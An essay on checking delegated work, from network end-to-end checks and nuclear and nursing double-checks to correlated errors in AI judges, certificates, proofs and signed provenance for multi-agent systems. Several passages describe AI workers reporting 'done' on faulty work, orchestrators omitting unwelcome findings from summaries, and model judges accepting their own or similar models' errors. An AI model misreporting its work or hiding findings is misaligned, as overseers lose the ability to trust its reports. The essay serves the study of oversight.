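Earlier checks are still useful when there is an end-to-end check. Suppose a network loses one packet in 100, and the sender resends the whole file whenever the end-to-end check finds a packet missing. A file of 100 packets arrives complete 37% of the time, so it needs fewer than three attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets would need about 23,000. If the network itself detects and resends most lost packets, so that only one in 10,000 goes missing, the longer file needs 1.1 attempts on average. The end-to-end check guarantees a correct file in both cases, but without the network's own checks, the longer file takes too many attempts to be practical.

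Checks along the way are therefore worth doing when errors are common and a late failure means repeating a lot of work. They can be imperfect, because the final check will catch what they miss. Saltzer and colleagues suggest starting with reliability measures that take little effort, then seeing how often the final check still fails. They add that the final recipient can run early checks itself, for example by comparing checksums for each part of the file as it arrives. A manager could test each service when its worker reports it finished, and keep the ten-minute test for the end.

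Delegated work gives further reasons to check early. If a file transfer fails, computer A still has the original and can try again. A company that has deleted a database or paid the wrong supplier may not be able to start again, so it needs a check before it takes a step like that. An early check also helps to locate a fault, whereas a failed test of the whole system may leave 20 services to search.

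### Where the comparison with delegated work breaks down

The file transfer has an exact standard of success, since the copy on B must match the original on A in every bit. Most delegated work has no original to compare it with, because producing the correct version was the task. A manager who orders a market analysis or a new program can test some of its properties, such as whether the program runs or the figures agree with their sources, but the work can pass all those tests and still be wrong. While a checksum detects almost any change, including one nobody thought of, a test detects only errors that its author had in mind or that happen to affect the result it checks.

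Even a matching checksum doesn't show that the file was right to begin with. If A's copy contains a mistake, B will receive the same mistake. Similarly, an orchestrator can misunderstand what the manager wanted, then check a worker's result perfectly against its own mistaken instructions. Saltzer and colleagues warn that designers must identify the ends carefully. People at the ends can need different things from the same sound. In a phone call, listeners prefer a brief crackle to a delay, and they can ask the speaker to repeat something. In a recorded message, delay hardly matters, but accuracy does because the listener can't ask.

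Retrying also works better for files than for delegated work. A lost packet will probably arrive the second time, but a worker that wrongly believes the configuration file determines the address may repeat the same steps and report "done" again. People can also adapt to the checks, which a network fault can't do. Wirecard's forgers produced the documents that the auditors had asked for.

Saltzer and colleagues moved checks towards the ends because the application has more information about its requirements than the network does. The most important difference in a chain of delegation is that this knowledge is divided. The manager knows what the work is for, but the worker knows how the service is set up and which test might reveal a fault. A manager who insists on checking everything personally may choose a poor test, while a worker who chooses the test may pick one that the work will pass.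 A reasonable division is for the recipient to decide what result would count as success, for people or agents who know the system to say how to test for it, and for someone other than the worker to run the test.

Auditors work under similar limits. They have no correct set of accounts to compare with the company's, so they combine evidence from different sources and look for contradictions. But for some claims in the accounts, they can come close to an end-to-end check. No one could have calculated the right value for all of Wirecard's business from the outside, but auditors could find out whether a bank held €1.9 billion by asking the bank.

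## Why a second checker often misses what the first missed

When nobody can test a result directly, organisations often add another checker. The calculation that three readers cut the manager's risk from 64% to 12% depends on their misses being unrelated, but in practice the misses usually overlap. Dependence between checks is the degree to which a second check fails in the same cases as the first.

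Suppose the lead asks another agent to check service 14. The agent may open the same configuration file as the worker and find the same correct address. It may run on the same model and share the worker's assumption that such services take their address from the file. It may read that the worker has already confirmed the address, and look no further. A human checker who has just approved 200 services without finding a fault may only glance at this one.

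### Dependence formulas from the nuclear industry

In nuclear power plants, one operator often sets a valve and another checks it. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) to estimate how often such arrangements fail. They published its final form in 1983 as Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Suppose a checker working alone misses a share k of errors. For each of THERP's five levels of dependence, the table shows the share this checker misses when an earlier checker has missed the same error. The last column applies the formulas to the three readers in the migration example, who would each miss 50% alone, and treats each reader as dependent on the one before.

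| Dependence | Miss rate after an earlier miss | If k is 10% | Chance that the manager's total is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 12% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 13% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 23% | 15% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 25% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40% |

If the readers are completely dependent on one another, the second and third add nothing, so the manager faces the same 40% risk as with one reader. A little dependence does little harm here because these readers are poor, but good checkers lose much more. Three independent checkers who each miss 10% of false reports would together let through one in 1,000, but with high dependence they would let through 30 in 1,000.

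An analyst chooses the level by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. As Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out, all five formulas are versions of one equation:

miss rate after an earlier miss = a + (1 − a)k,

where a is the degree of dependence. One way to read it is that the second checker repeats the first one's mistake with probability a and otherwise performs as usual. The handbook sets a at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100% for the five levels. Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for these values and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

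Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from how often student operators who failed at one action while starting up a simulated reactor also failed at a later one. In the eight pairs of actions they give as examples, *a* ranged from 20% to 100%, but each estimate relies on only one or two students who failed both actions. One of the 100% values comes from a single student. They call the analysis preliminary. The formulas are therefore better for showing how much a plausible amount of dependence would matter than for predicting how much there is.

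### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting each other, in the hope that their errors will be independent. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions do fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input, and the vote will be far more reliable than any one program.

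In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

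Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Programmers who had different teachers in different states still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine also failed on every one of those inputs.

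About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference on paper but does on a computer that rounds its results. More than one student forgot one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had already used it and its ambiguities had been corrected. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

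Algirdas Avižienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said the experiment used a "casual programming process" and inadequate testing, and argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams each wrote the same program in a different language. Only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

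About five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote fails whenever a majority of the programs are wrong at the same time, whatever the reason. Many of their programs had failed together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. They found no sign that the six-language study had tested whether failures coincided. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a method similar to their critics'. The team that analysed the data included one of those critics, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

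Knight and Leveson have the better argument about independence, because they and NASA measured it, while the published results of the six-language study include no such measurement. But Knight and Leveson did not claim that voting is useless. Their programs failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, and groups of three failed about 40 times. This is a large improvement, although groups of three would have failed only about once per million if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA experiment, voting cut failures from about 6,000 per million to 200.

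A larger experiment might not show how far such a vote can be trusted in an aircraft or a reactor. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that nobody can establish independence by experiment for software that must almost never fail, because its failures are too rare to count and joint failures are rarer still.

### Two nurses and one dose

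Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before the first nurse gives them. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs with a single check and 2.12 with a second check. If the second check caused the difference, it prevented about 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached patients. The study's researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

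Koyama and colleagues later reviewed the research and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, overstates this finding by presenting it as evidence that double-checking is not effective. Most of the studies had not defined independent double-checking or had not measured whether nurses did it, as *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* notes in its summary of the review. Those studies therefore cannot show whether the method failed or nurses did not follow it.

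Nurses record many different things as a double check. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse might hold up the syringe and ask, "Five milligrams, right?", so the second nurse hears an answer before looking at the prescription. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a completed form does not show which kind of check took place. The reasons it lists for nurses not following the procedure include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that a check is unnecessary.

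In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors prepared an opioid in a simulation with deliberate hazards. The median participant performed one of the seven steps of the double check. Almost half checked the dose, but fewer than 30% completed any of the other steps. The median participant still caught or avoided six of the eight hazards, evidently more through ordinary care with the drug than through the double check.

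### Relying on the other checker

A second checker can also make the first one worse. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined whether more guards would make nuclear facilities more secure. Guards may relax when they know others are on duty, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. An additional guard could also help thieves. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a team of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a team of ten has almost a 10% chance.

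Sagan draws on theory and selected cases, which show how redundancy can backfire but not how often. Two checkers can do worse than one even if each loses only a moderate amount of effort. A reader who feels solely responsible might catch 80% of errors. If two readers each count on the other and catch only 50%, together they catch 75%, even if their misses are unrelated. Each would have to catch just over 55% to match the single reader.

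People also tend to accept a computer's output instead of looking for themselves, which is called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that announced important events and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed correctly, students with the aid missed it about 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events.

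In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether putting a second person at the gauges would help. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions, so a second person who also watched the aid added no protection against these errors.

An orchestrator may likewise keep an answer it has already accepted. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one subagent a risky goal. When another subagent contradicted its response, orchestrators still acted on that response in 72% of cases.

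### Errors that are too rare to expect

People who check good work seldom find errors, which makes them more likely to miss the few that are there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which participants searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

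Part of this effect may come from people responding too quickly. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their last answer, most of the additional misses disappeared, so people may have seen the tool just after pressing "no". Wolfe's group later found that the effect largely persisted with more realistic images of luggage, even when people could correct themselves. Reading status reports is a different task, so the percentages will not carry over exactly.

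A good first check will therefore make the second one harder. If 5% of reports are false and the first checker catches 80% of those, only about one in 96 of the approved reports is still false. The second checker then works with errors about as rare as the rarest tools in Wolfe's experiment. This problem would remain even if the two checkers had different training and never spoke to each other. (Airports try to keep screeners alert by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags.)

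Swain and Guttmann expected something similar on daily inspection rounds at nuclear plants. They estimated that an inspector with no checklist and no special instructions has a 10% chance of noticing a valve in the wrong position on the first day. The chance falls to 5% on the second day and 2.5% on the third, because the wrong position begins to look normal. With one inspector on each of three shifts, there is about a 50% chance that anyone notices within 30 days. But if the supervisor asks the inspector to look at that particular valve, the chance of noticing on that round is 99.9%.

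All of these figures are expert judgements, but the gap between 10% and 99.9% is so large that it would still matter if both were badly off. The only difference between the two cases is whether the person walking past the valve knows what to look for.

### Language models that share mistakes

An AI reviewer may have learned the same wrong things as the agent it reviews. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that fail on the same inputs, and "conformity bias" for agents that reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

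Using a model from another company should reduce the errors that come from shared training, but perhaps by less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time by chance. They actually did so about 60% of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

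Models from the same company, or built on the same base architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could be an artefact of errors in the answer key, because two models that both answer a question correctly will appear to share a mistake if the official answer is wrong.

The 60% is also a narrower measure than the one the THERP formulas give. It is the chance that two wrong answers match, not the chance that the second model is wrong when the first one is. Matching still matters when a reviewer works out its own answer and compares, because a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation instead of revealing a disagreement. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, the judges, as expected, overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same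 company, because they marked shared errors as correct.

Measuring how alike two models are is harder than it sounds, because good models agree most of the time simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and independent of each other, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which gives 82% agreement by chance. A standard measure called error consistency corrects for this:

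k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

(This k is unrelated to the miss rate in THERP.) If the two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, k would be 0.5. A value of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for the probability each model gives to each answer.

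Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

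### When models review their own errors

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier and tested mostly general knowledge. Newer research comes closer to the situation of a lead choosing a reviewer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing who had written them. The researchers adjusted for differences in how readily each model accepts answers in general and in how convincing each model's errors are to all six.

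All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a model that accepted 30% of comparable errors by others would accept between 50% and 79% of its own. The models did not know which answers were theirs, so deliberate favoritism can't explain the difference. More likely, whatever led a model to a wrong answer also leads it to accept that answer when checking it.

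How a model encounters its error also seems to matter. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when they were presented as coming from outside. A fresh reviewer should therefore do better than the worker checking itself in the same conversation, but *Verification Mirage* suggests that a fresh start removes only part of the problem.

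Repeating a review with the same model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, so almost half of the problems they found appeared in only one review. Another attempt can catch errors that the model missed by chance, but not errors that it never recognises.

The best evidence for mixing models comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking whether agents' work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This conflicts with the idea that the best models have all become alike, at least when they judge concrete work rather than exam questions.

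But a low overlap does not prove independence. If overlap means the share of two checkers' combined errors that both made, two unrelated checkers that each err 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. The figure also combines two opposite mistakes, accepting bad work and rejecting good work. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks and often turned optional conditions into requirements, so many of its errors were probably rejections of good work. A strict checker and a lenient one will have few errors in common, but that doesn't show how often both would accept the same false report. One typical error in the study was treating partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, as the worker for service 14 did.

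### Three forms of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems, software and hardware, divides independence into three forms and generally calls for all three for the most critical software.

| Form | What the standard describes | What an AI reviewer can have |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not develop the system form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where possible | Part of it, if it starts from the original request and runs its own tests |
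| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without pressure from the developers | All of it, if someone outside the project instructs the reviewer and receives its report |
| Financial | An organisation other than the developer controls the budget for checking | All of it, if someone outside the project sets aside the computing budget |

Technical independence is the hardest for an AI reviewer to achieve. A new agent that took no part in the migration may still understand the problem the same way the worker did if it runs on the same model. A model from another company is more independent, though the work on correlated errors suggests not completely. The reviewer should also receive the manager's original request, in case the orchestrator misunderstood it.

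The other two forms depend on who runs the reviewer and have little to do with which model it uses. Suppose the orchestrator starts the reviewer, tells it to "confirm that the configuration is correct", and decides what to do with the answer. Even a very capable reviewer can then check only what the orchestrator tells it to check, and the orchestrator can leave an unwelcome finding out of its summary to the manager. A weaker model that takes its instructions from the manager and reports directly to the manager would have more managerial independence.

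If the orchestrator has one budget for the whole job and the migrations use more than planned, less money will be left for checking. This is most likely when the work has gone badly, which is when the manager most needs the check. A separate budget for checking would prevent this.

### Differences that help

A checker can be formally independent and still repeat the first check. The US nuclear regulator faced this problem with backup digital systems. According to a National Academies report, it assumed in its 1996 guidelines that two systems were diverse enough if they differed in programming language, hardware, function, signal and design. But it also accepted two systems from the same vendor, written in the same language, if each performed a different function.

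For checks on delegated work, giving the second checker different information from the first usually helps most. For service 14, the second checker would look for new invoices in the database instead of reading the configuration file again. Even a mediocre checker can be valuable if the check is independent. At high dependence, a checker who misses 20% of errors when working alone will miss 60% of the errors the first checker missed. An independent checker who misses 40% of errors when working alone would also miss 40% of those, and so would catch more of them.

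A different method can help a second checker even when both checkers have the same information. A reader who recalculates a total before seeing the reported one can't be swayed by it, unlike a nurse who hears the dose before checking it. Instructions can also change the method. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested two models as reviewers of research manuscripts, recommends asking the model to verify specific things because such prompts take little effort, though not as a complete solution. It suggests more tentatively that a mixture of models might do better than either alone.

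A reviewer with different incentives helps most when an error is visible but unwelcome. A lead that must report all five services finished by noon has a reason to accept a doubtful answer, and so does any reviewer whose work the lead evaluates. A reviewer who answers to the manager and loses nothing by reporting a fault has no such reason. Training also shapes an AI reviewer's incentives, and may have rewarded it, like the worker, for ending reports confidently.

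Knight and Leveson concluded that separating programmers and hoping they will differ may not be enough. They pointed to hardware designers, who look for causes that could make all the copies fail together and then change the design to remove them. Before appointing a second checker, a manager can likewise ask how the first check could pass when the work is wrong. For service 14, the second checker would then examine the running service instead of the file.

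## Reports that can be checked cheaply: certificates, provenance records and proofs

The lead could find the fault in service 14 with a one-minute query because a working service happens to leave rows in the new database. A worker can also make such a check possible on purpose by delivering a checkable artefact, an output built so that a recipient can test the claim about it with much less effort than redoing the work. The recipient then has less need to know how capable or honest the worker is, or whether a second checker would make the same mistakes.

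### Answers that come with a certificate

Suppose the manager wants to update all 20 services over one weekend, each on either Saturday or Sunday. Some pairs must not be down on the same day, because one service is the backup for the other. A worker has to find a schedule that puts the two services in each of these pairs on different days.

If the worker finds a schedule, the lead can check it against the list of pairs. If the worker reports that no schedule exists, there seems to be nothing to inspect. The worker is claiming that all 2^20 (about a million) ways to spread 20 services over two days fail.

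But five pairs from the list can be enough to prove it: 3 and 8, 8 and 11, 11 and 14, 14 and 17, and 17 and 3. If service 3 goes on Saturday, service 8 has to go on Sunday, 11 on Saturday, 14 on Sunday and 17 on Saturday. But 17 can't share a day with 3. Starting on Sunday leads to the same contradiction. The lead only has to confirm that these five pairs are on the manager's list, and can ignore the other 15 services.

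In mathematical terms, the services are the points of a graph, the pairs are lines between them, and the two days are colours. If the graph contains a loop with an odd number of lines, the points cannot be coloured so that every line joins two different colours. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this problem as its first example of a certifying algorithm, which delivers a certificate with each answer. A separate program, the checker, takes the question, the answer and the certificate, and accepts the answer only if the certificate proves it right.

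The worker's program can find the loop with little extra work. It puts one service on Saturday, everything paired with it on Sunday, everything paired with those on Saturday, and so on, recording which service led to each. If two paired services end up on the same day, it traces the steps back from both until the trails meet. Because the two services share a day, the trails have either both an even number of steps or both an odd number, so their combined number is even. The line between the two services adds one, which makes the loop's total odd.

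The lead needs to know only that a loop like this makes a schedule impossible. It does not need to know whether every impossible schedule contains such a loop, or how the worker found this one. If the checker rejects the certificate, the answer may still be right, but the lead has no reason to accept it.

Certificates work for arithmetic too. A worker might report that 21 is the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The lead can easily confirm that 21 divides both, but a larger number might do so as well. As a certificate, the worker adds the numbers −3 and 7, because

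−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the answer, needs only a small change to produce the two extra numbers.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher turned to certificates after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991, the library gained a program that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. Finding the mistake took them some days. As McConnell and colleagues note, users had accepted the program's answers partly because its algorithm was known to be correct, but the programmer had made an error in coding it.

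Mehlhorn and Näher rewrote the program to justify both answers. If the answer is "planar", the program gives a way to draw the graph without crossings, and if it is "non-planar", the program identifies a part of the graph that can't be drawn that way. The first version was much slower than the old program on large graphs, and they needed some time to develop one that was equally fast.

Some certificates show that a result can't be improved. McConnell and colleagues give an example in which a program has joined ten of a graph's 12 points into five pairs along its lines, leaving two points unpaired. To show that a sixth pair is impossible, the certificate marks four points and a separate group of three. Every line either touches one of the four or joins two of the three. Each of the four can belong to only one pair, and the group of three has room for only one pair of its own, so there can't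 be more than 4 + 1 = 5 pairs.

LEDA's program for finding the largest number of pairs has 330 lines of code, and the explanation and proof take up more than 20 pages. The checker fits on one page, and its programmers thought it was obviously correct. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that an attempt to prove this formally revealed a flaw. The checker never tested whether each pair was a line in the graph, so it could have accepted one that was not. The lead would make the same mistake if it followed the worker's argument about the five pairs without checking that they were on the manager's list.

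### Programs that come with a proof

A certificate covers one answer, but a program may run thousands of times on inputs nobody has seen yet. To rely on the program, a recipient needs an argument that covers all of those inputs.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can check that a program from an untrusted source obeys a safety policy before running it. The recipient first publishes the policy, for instance that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The producer then derives a logical statement from the program's instructions which, if true, means that the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the statement and sends the proof with the program. The recipient derives the statement again from the program it received and checks each step of the proof with a simple validator.

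Finding a proof can be hard and may need human help, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The recipient independently derives the statement to be proved, because someone could have changed the program in transit. A change to the program will usually change that statement, so the old proof will no longer prove it. If the proof still works, the changed program is safe too.

The recipient doesn't have to know who wrote the program. Necula considered signatures a weak alternative, because even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. An earlier paper by Necula and Lee, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, emphasised that the core of an operating system could check such proofs without cryptography or a trusted third party.

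However, the proof covers only what the policy requires. One of Necula's examples is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns a whole number. It does not show that this number is the sum, so a function that always returned zero could also come with a valid proof.

Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, can handle much broader claims. In Isabelle, the assistant that Abdulaziz and colleagues used, every proof has to pass through a small core program called the kernel, which applies the rules of logic. A bug in the many surrounding tools that help people find proofs can lead to an error message, but not to a false theorem. A recipient that trusts the kernel and has carefully read what the theorem claims can therefore accept a proof from a worker it doesn't trust, including an AI agent.

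The recipient saves effort, but the producer may have to do far more work. Mehlhorn and a colleague tried to formally verify LEDA's checkers in about 2000 but failed. A larger group succeeded with some of them between 2011 and 2014. The group estimated that formally verifying the 330-line program would take several years of work.

### Finding the step on which two workers disagree

Most long computations come with neither a certificate nor a proof. Cryptographic methods can produce a short proof that a provider ran a program correctly, but according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), this takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. Proving a single training step of a small neural network with 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes.

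A client could instead give the same job to two providers and compare the results. If the results differ, the client has to find out which is right without repeating the whole job. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how to do this with very little work. A later version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its name.

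The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Two providers can therefore check whether the entire states of their computers match by comparing hashes.

If the job has a million steps, the providers agree on the state before the first step and disagree on the state after the last. The client asks both for the hash of the state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the trouble lies in the second half, and if they differ, it lies in the first half. The client then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. In this example, one provider makes a mistake at step 700,001:

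| Round | Compare the states after step | Result | The dispute lies between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,000 and 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 500,000 and 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Same | 625,000 and 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Same | 687,500 and 750,000 |
| ... | | | |
| 20 | | | 700,000 and 700,001 |

Each round halves the range, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so about 20 rounds are enough. The client then runs one step itself, starting from the state both providers agree on. At least one of them must have got this step wrong, and the client can see which.

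The guarantee requires at least one honest provider, meaning one that ran the program exactly as the client specified. One honest provider among ten is enough, while a majority vote would need six. If all the providers are dishonest and give different answers, the client will expose all but one and accept that one's wrong answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. Two providers that use the same faulty software can give the same wrong answer without intending to cheat, for the same reasons that second checkers miss what the first one missed.

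Arun and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Gensyn, adapted the method to the training of neural networks. Both providers save hashes at, say, 20 points during training and send them all at once, which is quicker than the many rounds of questions that halving requires. The providers then repeat only the stretch in which their hashes diverge, saving hashes at 20 new points within it, and continue in this way until they reach a single training step. In total they repeat 1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + ... of the training, which is less than 6%. They narrow the dispute down to one operation within that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Recalculating this operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

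Even honest providers can get different results if their hardware adds numbers in a different order, because computers round as they calculate. If a computer adds 10^20 and −10^20 and then 1, it gets 1, but if it adds −10^20 and 1 first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. Arun and colleagues wrote replacement software that performs all such operations in a fixed order. On one type of chip, it made training and running a small Llama model about 60% slower. With two providers, the total computation is still less than ten times that of running the program once.

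This requirement limits what refereed delegation can do for AI agents. Two honest agents will usually write different code for the same task, so they would disagree from the first step even though neither is at fault. The method suits programs that the agents run, if those programs always give the same result. For example, two workers could each convert a copy of the invoice table and compare hashes of the results, but this would not show whether service 14 uses the new table.

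### Records of where an artefact came from

A provenance record describes where an artefact came from and the steps that produced it. Without one, for instance, a lead that receives a finished program from a worker can't easily tell whether the worker built it from the source code that the company reviewed.

In-toto is one of two widely used schemes for recording how software was produced. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one and which files should pass between them. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. The recipient checks that the right parties signed and that the hashes of the files leaving one step match those of the files entering the next, which would reveal a file swapped between steps.

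Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how far a recipient can rely on the record of a build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. At the first level, a record exists. At the second, the service that runs the build creates and signs the record. At the third, the service must also keep the signing key away from the build steps the developer controls, so the developer cannot forge the record.

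A correct signature is little help if someone has tampered with the build system. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds replaced a source file during builds of Orion, its network-monitoring program. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a regular update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. A signed record from the same build system would probably have named the clean source code, so it would not have revealed the change either.

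An independent party could have exposed the change if the build had been reproducible. A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Rebuilding the program is a form of re-performance, and the comparison is very precise because a single changed bit gives a different hash. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as the time of day or the order in which the computer lists files. A matching build shows that the program came from the stated source code, but the source code may still contain errors.

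### A signature at every level

The manager of a long chain cannot apply even easy checks to everything. Tomašev and colleagues start from this problem in their proposal for signed attestations. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no contract with C. B may want to keep its supplier secret, privacy rules may prevent A from seeing the data, and A and C may use different monitoring systems. It is also unreasonable to expect a person whose assistant delegates through several agents to audit the last one.

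They therefore want A to rely on B's signed summary of C's performance, with a trusted third party certifying B's monitoring. In their example, the summary lists a subtask as completed, with a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of processor time. When B delivers its work, it includes all the signed statements from further down the chain.

There is a good case for this arrangement, since B is closest to C's work and probably understands it best. The signatures also make it clear who is responsible. In the proposal, each agent is responsible for everything it was given to do, including work it subcontracts. A can claim damages from B, and B from C. B can't later deny having vouched for C, which gives it a reason to check C's work before signing. At certain points in a long chain, an agent would have to accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority.

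But a signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. The signature would be equally valid whether the score of 0.87 came from B's test of the finished work or from C's opinion of itself. Certification reduces this risk, but it shows that B has a good procedure, not that B followed it this time. BF Borgers, for example, had a procedure with three signatures for every working paper.

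A signature is more useful if it covers a statement that A can test. B could sign the hash of the finished work, the test it ran and the result. For service 14, B might sign a statement that a certain query found 12 new invoices in the new database at 14:05. A can run the same query. If B never ran it, B has signed a claim that A can disprove in a minute. A doesn't have to test every statement to benefit, since B can't know which ones A will choose.

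Who holds the signing key also matters. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) propose that the software running an agent sign a hash of each output. The agent doesn't have the key and can't fill in the signed fields. When one company's agent delegates to another company's agent, both companies sign the record of the delegation, so someone who steals one company's key can't use it to claim that the other ordered the work. In a small test, these records added about 40 milliseconds to tasks that took about 800. Liu and Yu stress that if an attacker manipulates the agent, the software will still sign the manipulated output.

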